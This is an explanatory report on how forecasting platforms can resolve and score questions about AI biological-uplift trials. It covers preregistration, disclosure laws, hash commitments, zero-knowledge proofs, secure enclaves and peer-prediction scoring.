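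The rule for counting people who leave early can decide the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excluded one participant who did not finish the study, leaving ten in each group. Hong and colleagues instead counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing. Suppose two of ten people with a model complete the task and one of ten without it does, and one other person in the second group leaves early. If everyone is counted, the rates are 20% and 10%, which is a doubling. If the person who left is excluded, the second rate rises to 11%, and the difference is less than a doubling.

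The hazard exception needs the most care. If the board reads only the sentence the trial produced, it will find "did not find a doubling" much easier to clear, and whether the finding is withheld will again depend on the result. The board should judge both possible sentences before the trial and clear both or neither. Withdrawing clearance afterwards would achieve little, since most readers would take the announcement as a Yes. The sponsor should also name the board's members, as Active Site did.

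The public entry need not describe the task in full. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise evaluators to disclose as much about the task's design, including how they chose it, as is feasible and advisable given information hazards. A sponsor can register the outcome it will measure in one sentence and keep the laboratory protocol private.

### What Active Site registered

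Active Site's trial is the clearest example of an uplift study registered in advance. Before participants began work, the researchers filed a dated plan on AsPredicted, a public registration site. The plan set the primary outcome as completion of all three core tasks, and included the sample size and a one-sided test of whether people with models did better. The researchers also registered which output of a public random-number service would assign people to groups, so nobody could redo the assignment unnoticed. They filed a second registration, with the detailed statistical plan, after the trial had started but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

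The researchers planned for a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core workflow. The actual completion rates were nearly equal. However, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those in the internet group, a statistically significant difference. A sponsor that wanted to announce uplift could have led with that figure. But the registration named the whole core workflow, so readers could see that its completion rate was the main result.

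The researchers made some changes after registering the study. They replaced the planned statistical test because so few people finished, and they added an easier pass mark for the warm-up task on the second day. After the study, they cut the pass mark for producing a harmless virus to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. These changes look reasonable, but the example question depends on counts of who passed, so its wording should specify whether the original or the amended mark applies.

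The change of statistical test matters less, because the question's resolution doesn't depend on statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such studies will mostly be too small for significance to be a useful standard.

Other uplift studies have used different protections against selective reporting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers who collected the data did not see any results until they had finished. This blinding makes it harder to stop collecting at a convenient moment, which is a concern because the study ended one set of questions early, but it does not commit anyone to publishing.

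Registration is weaker protection for tests that need no human participants. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can vary the prompt, the model, its settings and the way they read its answers, and that each extra run costs almost nothing. The paper is about studies that use AI systems as experimental subjects, but the warning also applies to benchmarks. A developer could run a benchmark fifty ways and then register the version it likes, which it could hardly do with a laboratory trial as expensive as Active Site's.

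Registering a plan is also not a promise to publish the results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* commits the organisation to "repeating and refining" its method, which is welcome, but forecasters would also want it to commit to publishing a minimum verdict from each new trial. A single verdict could change forecasts considerably. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models finished, against 5% of those without, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

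### Registered reports, embargoes and standing promises

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees in principle to publish whatever they find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they doubt.

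Registered reports have two drawbacks for uplift trials. The journal's promise to publish doesn't bind the sponsor, whose safety board can still make the researchers withdraw the paper. The format also adds a round of review to work that is already slow. METR points out that four new frontier models appeared while Active Site's trial was running, and proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, that are not tied to any one release. Registered reports would suit that kind of programme better than a hurried test before a launch.

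An embargo delays publication until a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, is a good model. It normally gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the 90 days would end. Outsiders now learn soon after the report that a finding exists, although they have to wait for its content. An uplift sponsor could do the same, but its end date must not depend on the result, so a promise to publish "when it is safe" would not be enough.

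A standing promise covers every trial that a developer or evaluator runs, so the sponsor cannot promise openness only for the trials it expects to go well. But the promise doesn't tell anyone that a particular trial has begun. Forecasters are best served by a standing promise to register every trial and publish a verdict from it, followed by a separate public entry for each trial.

### What the law requires

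California, New York and the European Union have written disclosure duties for developers of the most capable models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the final text published by the New York State Senate, copies much of SB 53 but does not take effect until January 2027. The EU code of practice is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

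| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Final version July 2025; regulators can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework; with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
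| What they may remove | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Material that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Must they explain removals? | Yes, as far as the reason for the removal allows | Yes, on the same terms | The measure on publication sets no such duty |
| What they must keep | The unredacted information, for five years | The same | Details of evaluations and results, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market |

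The first column comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The EU column is based on the code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), and the enforcement dates come from SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

None of these texts would guarantee an answer to the example question. They call for summaries or high-level descriptions, and a developer could probably comply by reporting that it treats a model as High risk. In California and New York, the report is due when the developer releases the model, but a laboratory trial may finish months later. If the developer decides not to release the model because the trial found a doubling, no public report is due. California does require large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but those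 summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The duty to explain redactions is more useful. If a developer redacts the result of a novice trial and describes what it removed, the resolver at least learns that a result exists. But the developer may be able to avoid revealing even that by leaving the trial out of its summary, because then it has redacted nothing. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an omission that made the summary misleading might break the law. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

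A large developer could use these laws to bind itself. Both states require large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so if a developer's framework promised a published verdict from every uplift trial, breaking that promise would be a violation. In New York the penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer could still rewrite the framework after seeing a bad result, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and forecasters would notice. New York's new oversight office can also consider further publication requirements, so it could in principle ask for such verdicts itself.

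The retention periods help only if someone can later read the records. The code's records are available to the EU's AI Office on request. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted information but set no date for making it public. Outsiders also need a way to check that a document has not changed in the meantime, which a cryptographic seal can provide.

### How well sponsors keep their promises

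The best evidence comes from medicine. US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on the website ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results there, whatever they are, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had posted results by the deadline, and 64% had posted them by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

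If uplift sponsors met their deadlines 41% of the time, regardless of the result, a platform that resolved silence as No would again get a calibrated forecast of about 0.12. The promise would have made almost no improvement on the forecast for the original secretive sponsor. Voiding the late trials would keep the forecast at 0.30, so voiding is the better default when a sponsor is merely disorganised. But if a sponsor reliably publishes null results on time, a missed deadline suggests that the trial found a doubling.

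An AI developer may well do better than the average clinical sponsor, because it has to publish one sentence instead of pages of results and many people would be watching. But developers have missed easier deadlines. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks later. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI promised to finish its safety framework within three months. It missed the May deadline and published the framework in August.

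In both lapses the paperwork eventually appeared, and neither shows that a company hid an alarming finding. They suggest that a platform should allow some time after the promised date before it applies its default rule. Registration also helps outsiders detect missing results. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing clinical results only because the trials were on a public list.

### Promising to publish an unknown danger

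Promising to publish a trial's full report before the result is known would be reckless, and no biosecurity board should clear such a promise. The trial might reveal an unexpected method, or show that a model is far more helpful than anyone had feared. A cautious sponsor may therefore object that nobody can responsibly promise to publish a discovery before knowing what it is.

But the sponsor only has to promise to publish whether the effect passed the threshold. Whatever happens in the laboratory, it will publish one of two short sentences that its board has already read. The promise does not oblige anyone to mention anything dangerous that a participant discovers. It also does not require the sponsor to disclose how large the effect was, so the published sentence would be the same whether 60% or 12% of people with the model finished, against 6% without it.

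Publishing a Yes could still encourage an attacker, especially if the sponsor names the model. The sponsor can reduce this risk by withholding the name, since the example question requires only that the trial used a frontier model, which an outside evaluator could confirm privately. Withholding the name works poorly if the sponsor is a developer with one obvious flagship model. That developer could set the publication date late enough to strengthen the model's safeguards first, provided it fixes the date before the trial. The added danger may be small anyway if the developer already tells the public that it treats the model as High risk in biology.

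For some trials, even the bare answer would be too dangerous to publish. This is more plausible for a test of whether a model can invent a new kind of weapon than for a test on a harmless laboratory workflow. The board should then refuse to clear either sentence, and the sponsor should announce before the trial begins that it will publish no verdict. A platform that knows this in June can decline to open the question or warn forecasters that it will be void unless another source supplies the answer.

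## Cryptographic commitments and proofs

A sponsor that keeps an uplift report secret for a year could quietly change it before anyone reads it. A hash commitment makes such a change detectable. The sponsor immediately publishes a short fingerprint of the report, and anyone who later receives the report can check that it matches.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string.

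### Sealing a verdict

Suppose that the sponsor of the example trial has its result on 15 October 2027 but doesn't want to publish it until the end of 2028. It could do the following:

1. Write the verdict: "The trial found a doubling."
2. Add a long random string, such as 9f27c4 and 26 more characters.
3. Put the combined text through the hash function and post the resulting fingerprint on a public register.
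4. At the end of 2028, publish the verdict and the random string.

Anyone can then run the published text through the same function. If the fingerprint matches the one on the register, the published text is the one the sponsor sealed in 2027.

Without the random string, the fingerprint would reveal the answer. A reader could compute the fingerprints of "The trial found a doubling" and "The trial did not find a doubling" and see which one was on the register. Sealing the completion counts instead would hardly help, because groups of 77 and 76 people allow only 78 × 77 = 6,006 possible pairs of counts, and a laptop could try them all in under a second. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion a second, a computer would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

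The seal proves that the sponsor had this exact text by the day the fingerprint appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 but withheld the dates of their discoveries, and their joint statement contains no fingerprint. If either company had posted a fingerprint of its method in September, it could publish the method later to prove that it had it by 1 October. Mathematicians could then also check whether the method worked.

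A trial result can't be checked that way, and a sponsor can seal a false verdict as easily as a true one. The sponsor could also seal both possible verdicts and later reveal the one it preferred, so the register should accept only one fingerprint per trial. The sponsor might also never reveal the text.

### Opening the seal without the sponsor

A sponsor can make its promise to reveal harder to break by encrypting the verdict and the random string, posting the encrypted file, and dividing the key among several trustees.

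In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The sponsor draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two trustees can redraw the line and find the 7, but one alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. If the sponsor uses a parabola instead of a line, recovering the key takes three trustees.

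Suppose any three of five trustees can open the file, and each has a 10% chance of losing her share or refusing to use it. If these failures are independent, the trustees can open the file 99% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of leaking her share early, the chance that at least three do so is below 1%. These figures would be far too optimistic if the trustees all depended on the sponsor for money or access.

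Alternatively, the sponsor can lock the file until a fixed date. Some public services release a new key at regular intervals, and software can encrypt a file so that only a future key will open it. An older method hides the key behind a long calculation, but how long the calculation will take is hard to predict. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

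Nobody can cancel a timed release if the file turns out to be dangerous, whereas trustees can refuse to open it. The sponsor should therefore use timed release only for a verdict that its safety board has already cleared, and give the full report a separate hash with no automatic release. Someone other than the sponsor should check the file before the sponsor encrypts it, because otherwise the sponsor could encrypt a blank file.

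### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic has used hash commitments on a large scale. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents about some of the flaws instead of describing them. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

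By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 fingerprints. The ledger page gives no total for how many the company has revealed, but its lists of public security advisories cover 98 different findings, or 1.3% of the ledger. The true number may be higher, because software maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so the low share does not by itself show that the company has broken its promise. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629.

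If Anthropic withdraws an entry from the ledger, the fingerprint stays on the list, marked as withdrawn, so a finding cannot silently disappear. A register of uplift trials could copy this rule. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the fingerprint. A resolver should use the date when someone outside the company first saved a copy.

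Some of the fingerprints are probably of mistaken findings. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms.

### Proving a fact about a secret object

Outsiders learn nothing from a hash commitment until the sponsor reveals the text. A zero-knowledge proof lets the sponsor prove one fact about a secret without revealing the rest. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) define it as a proof that reveals nothing beyond the validity of the claim, and credit the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

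A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red. The friend hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten right answers the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

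Alex Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to arms control in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector needs to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the host country will not let her see the design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the object and hides the measurements. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by the same researchers, says such barriers make inspection equipment much more complex and difficult to certify.

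Their protocol avoids recording the design in the first place. Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the steps:

1. The host secretly loads arrays of neutron detectors with the "negative" of an image of a reference warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object under test.
3. Neutrons pass through each item into its array. If the items match, the image fills in the negative and every detector ends at about the same count, whatever the design. If they differ, a pattern appears.

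A host with a fake could prepare a second negative to match it, but would have to guess which array the inspector would use on which item. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Their images came from computer simulations.

The protocol proves only that the two objects match. Someone must establish separately that the reference is a real warhead, perhaps by taking it from a deployed missile.

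### Proving a benchmark score

Running an AI model is a calculation, so a developer can prove that it did the calculation correctly. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and then proves that those weights produced each answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of this for evaluations. The method can also hide the individual answers and reveal only the score.

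Their models were tiny, but the technique has improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a newer system, FlashProve, in November 2026. The overhead figure for FlashProve below comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The other FlashProve figures, and the size of the largest model zkLLM can handle, come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system.

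| System | Largest language model | Cost of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token (a word or part of one) | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 388 seconds per run of a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |

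At Sable's rates, a benchmark of 500 questions with 4,096 tokens each would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one processor. But Sable's proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only one token per proof. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, but not for a written laboratory plan.

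Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A resolver could accept a proven score unless it fell very close to the question's threshold.

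South and colleagues point out that a score on a secret test is uninformative by itself, since the developer might have chosen easy questions. They suggest publishing a fingerprint of the test and comparing two models on that test. A regulator could also hold the questions.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can hide both the model and the questions with much less computation, but people have to trust the manufacturer. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator check that fingerprint, send in the encrypted weights and questions, and receive only the result they agreed to reveal.

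Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three benchmarks this way on a model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). They also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, which removes most of the extra cost. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that this mode slowed responses by about 21% to 30%.

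In 2024 OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tried the approach with UK AISI and Anthropic, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a much more realistic test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The private prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, among other subjects, and no model had ever processed them.

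The evaluators still had to trust Google for much of this, because they could not inspect all of its code and Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The paper does not report the score, so the test would not have resolved a question about how well Gemini did.

### What a proof leaves out of an uplift trial

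The calculation that resolves the example question is trivial. If m of M people with the model finish, and i of I people with only the internet do, the answer is Yes when

m ≥ 1 and m × I ≥ 2 × i × M

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether AI access at least doubled the rate at which participants completed a set of tasks. In Active Site's trial, 4 of 77 participants with AI access and 5 of 76 without it completed the tasks. The answer is No, because 4 × 76 = 304 is less than 2 × 5 × 77 = 770. If a trial with withheld results met the threshold, its sponsor could publish a cryptographic commitment to the results table and then prove, with little computation, that the answer is Yes without revealing either completion rate.

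But the proof would take the table as given, so a sponsor could invent all 153 rows and still produce a valid proof. The proof also could not show that the participants were novices, that the internet group avoided AI models, or that the laboratory staff graded the samples honestly.

Cryptography can make some kinds of cheating harder. If the sponsor posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's records each evening, it can't change them without detection after seeing the final count. The sponsor could also prove which model the participants used by checking a random sample of replies, as South and colleagues suggest for models in public use. If a weaker model had produced 10% of the replies, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

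Even with a zero-knowledge proof, someone the public trusts would have to watch the work or examine the samples. That person could then count the finishers and state that the ratio was at least two, which reveals no more than the proof would. The proof therefore adds little for the example question. It is more useful for a benchmark that a computer can grade, where it can replace a witness for everything except the choice of questions.

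## Scoring forecasts when the answer stays secret

If a sponsor never publishes its result in any form, a public platform has no outcome to put into the Brier score. A forecaster who spent a week on the example question then gets no more credit than one who entered 50% without any research. An agency that knows the result could score forecasters itself, as in a closed tournament.

Researchers have devised several ways to score people without knowing the outcome, by comparing each person's report with other people's. These methods are meant to give people a reason to think hard and answer honestly, which would make their forecasts worth reading even if the answer never comes out. They can't resolve a question, because they don't produce a Yes or a No.

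### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses product reviews to show that simply paying people to agree doesn't work. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 85% of customers like a good product while 45% like a bad one. A customer who dislikes the product will suspect it is bad, but she still thinks the next customer has a 54% chance of liking it. If the shop pays her for matching the next review, she will claim she liked it.

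Under peer prediction, the shop instead works out what her report implies about the next customer and scores that implied forecast. If she reports that she disliked the product, the shop enters a 54% chance that the next customer likes it. If she reports that she liked it, the shop enters 71%. She believes 54%, so with the Brier score, where lower is better, she expects:

Honest report: 0.54 × (0.54 − 1)² + 0.46 × (0.54 − 0)² = 0.25

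False report: 0.54 × (0.71 − 1)² + 0.46 × (0.71 − 0)² = 0.28

A customer does best by reviewing honestly if the other customers do too, if she and the shop start from the same probabilities, and if different experiences imply different forecasts. A shop can estimate the probabilities from its past reviews. For uplift, a platform would need to know how often specialists who try a model are impressed by it, both when a trial would find a doubling and when it would not. Too few trials have been run to estimate either figure.

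### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that does not require the organiser to know those probabilities. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. Her answer earns

ln(share of people who gave that answer / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. She also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.

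Suppose a platform asks specialists whether the example trial found a doubling. Thirty percent say Yes, but on average they had predicted that only 20% would. A Yes answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and a No answer scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Yes scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because it is more common than the specialists predicted.

The method relies on the fact that a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. People who believe Yes therefore tend to expect more Yes answers than people who believe No, and each person should expect the crowd to underestimate how common her own view is. Each respondent then does best by answering honestly, provided that there are many respondents, the others are honest, and everyone starts from the same beliefs and interprets evidence in the same way.

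*Surprising Popularity* points out that, unlike a prediction market, this method works even if the organisers never learn the truth. It also describes treating the surprisingly common answer as more likely to be true. A resolver who did that would be basing the resolution on specialists' opinions about a trial they had not seen.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that is easier to explain to forecasters. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer they get to that median. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

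Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee careful work. For example, suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on a figure, none of them gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues avoid the low-effort answers by assuming that at least one person always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same figure.

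The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, after excluding others who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They were randomly divided into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, and the reciprocal group tried to match their forecasts.

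| Group | People | What decided the prizes | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the real outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower scores are better, and zero is the control group's average. The medians are all negative because a few very inaccurate people raise that average. On best guesses, the reciprocal scoring group did about as well as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the control group. When the researchers scored each person's full range of estimates, from a very low figure to a very high one, the Brier group did significantly better than the reciprocal group.

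This is encouraging, but the superforecasters' prizes depended on what really happened, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a reason to be accurate. If a question will never resolve, the panel that everyone is trying to match can't be rewarded for accuracy.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each spent two weeks predicting US covid deaths, both under existing policy and under 13 other policies or bundles of policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can observe the effect of a policy that is never adopted, so the researchers paid forecasters more the closer they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven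 said they sometimes had not.

The forecasts of deaths as things stood could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 deaths by 29 September. The policy rankings may still have been sound, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence for that, since both could read the same epidemiological models and news.

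Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary scores for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. They argue that even modest improvements, confined to the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation.

### Self-resolving markets

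In the market that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed, forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, and everyone except the final few people earns

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

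where p is the forecast before hers, q is her own and r is the last one. If she moves the market from 30% to 50% and it closes at 60%, she gains 0.17. If it closes back at 30%, she loses 0.08. The final few people get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to check what they said.

Without that gap, a forecaster could gain by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes 49% and is followed by one person who knows almost nothing. If she claims 99%, her successor believes her and also says about 99%. If the market scored her only on how well her forecast fits her successor's, she would get −0.06 for the lie and −0.69 for the truth, where higher is better. When enough informed people come after her, their evidence outweighs the lie. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

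The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, update them perfectly, and each have evidence that is independent of the others' given the true answer. Independence is implausible for uplift because most outsiders would rely on the same few trials, system cards and rumours, so additional forecasters may add little new information.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is even more sceptical and compares a market that settles itself to a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's predictions later proved correct for 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real results to settle it, so its accuracy isn't evidence that a market would work if everyone knew it would settle itself.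 Srinivasan and colleagues also want experimental tests of their design.

### Shared errors and private secrets

These methods all reward a forecaster for anticipating other people, so they can't correct a mistake everyone makes. In Active Site's trial, for example, the median forecast for novices with models was 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster predicted 8% for novices with the internet alone and 16% for those with models, while the median virologist predicted 30% and 40%.

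Suppose Active Site had kept its result secret and the institute had scored everyone against the overall median of 27%. A forecaster who said 27% would have received a perfect score, while one who said 5%, which was almost exactly right, would have been marked as 22 points off and had a reason to move closer to 27% next time. Scoring everyone against the superforecasters' 16% would have helped, but that was still about three times the actual result.

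If no forecaster has seen a secret result, the forecasts will be the same whatever the trial found. If one forecaster has seen it, reciprocal scoring rewards her for ignoring it. Suppose an official knows that the example trial found a doubling, and the other group's median is 30%. Her squared error against that median is 0.49 if she forecasts 100% and zero if she forecasts 30%.

Karger and colleagues anticipated the general problem of private information and recommended large teams. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. Large teams help with an article in a little-known language, but not with a classified result. If each member had a 0.1% chance of having seen the result, the team would miss it 95% of the time.

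The official does better in a self-resolving market, because later forecasters see her forecast and may follow it. But they have to decide whether she knows something, because a bluffer could make the same forecast.

### Agreeing on an empty answer

Forecasters could also all give the same number without doing any work. In the shopping example, if every customer reports that she liked every product, each gets a Brier score of about 0.08, compared with an average of about 0.22 for honest customers. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people could collude like this. Forecasters on an uplift question might not need to talk to each other to do so, because 50% or the latest published forecast would be an obvious choice.

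In the market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd that settles on one number earns less than an honest crowd. The Bayesian truth serum has a similar protection, since an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts scores ln(1) = 0. For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges grade people's written reasoning. In a small invited panel, these measures would probably deter most cheating and laziness, but they would not help a diligent panel that shares a wrong belief.

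Peer-based scores may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for judging forecasts on a single secret question. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate people from lucky ones, and comparing forecasters with one another could identify the good ones sooner. A platform could use such scores to decide whose uplift forecasts to weight more heavily, then check that choice against questions that resolve.

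### Linked public questions

A platform can also open a related question that will resolve publicly. Forecasters then get a real score, and readers learn something about the secret answer. How much they learn depends on how closely the two questions are linked.

The Forecasting Research Institute examined a link of this kind in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the institute published the study in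 July 2025.

Taken at face value, that result should have moved the median expert a long way from 0.3% towards 1.5%. But only half of the forecast had resolved. Anyone could check whether a model had matched the virologists, but nobody had scored the judgement that this goes with five times the risk. When the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters for Active Site's trial later that year, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and the 1.5% estimate had assumed other capabilities too, so the two figures don't contradict each other. They suggest, though, that when the condition is met, people may raise their estimates less than they predicted.

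A resolver who used the virology test as a stand-in for the example question would have entered Yes, but the results of Active Site's trial would have led to a No.

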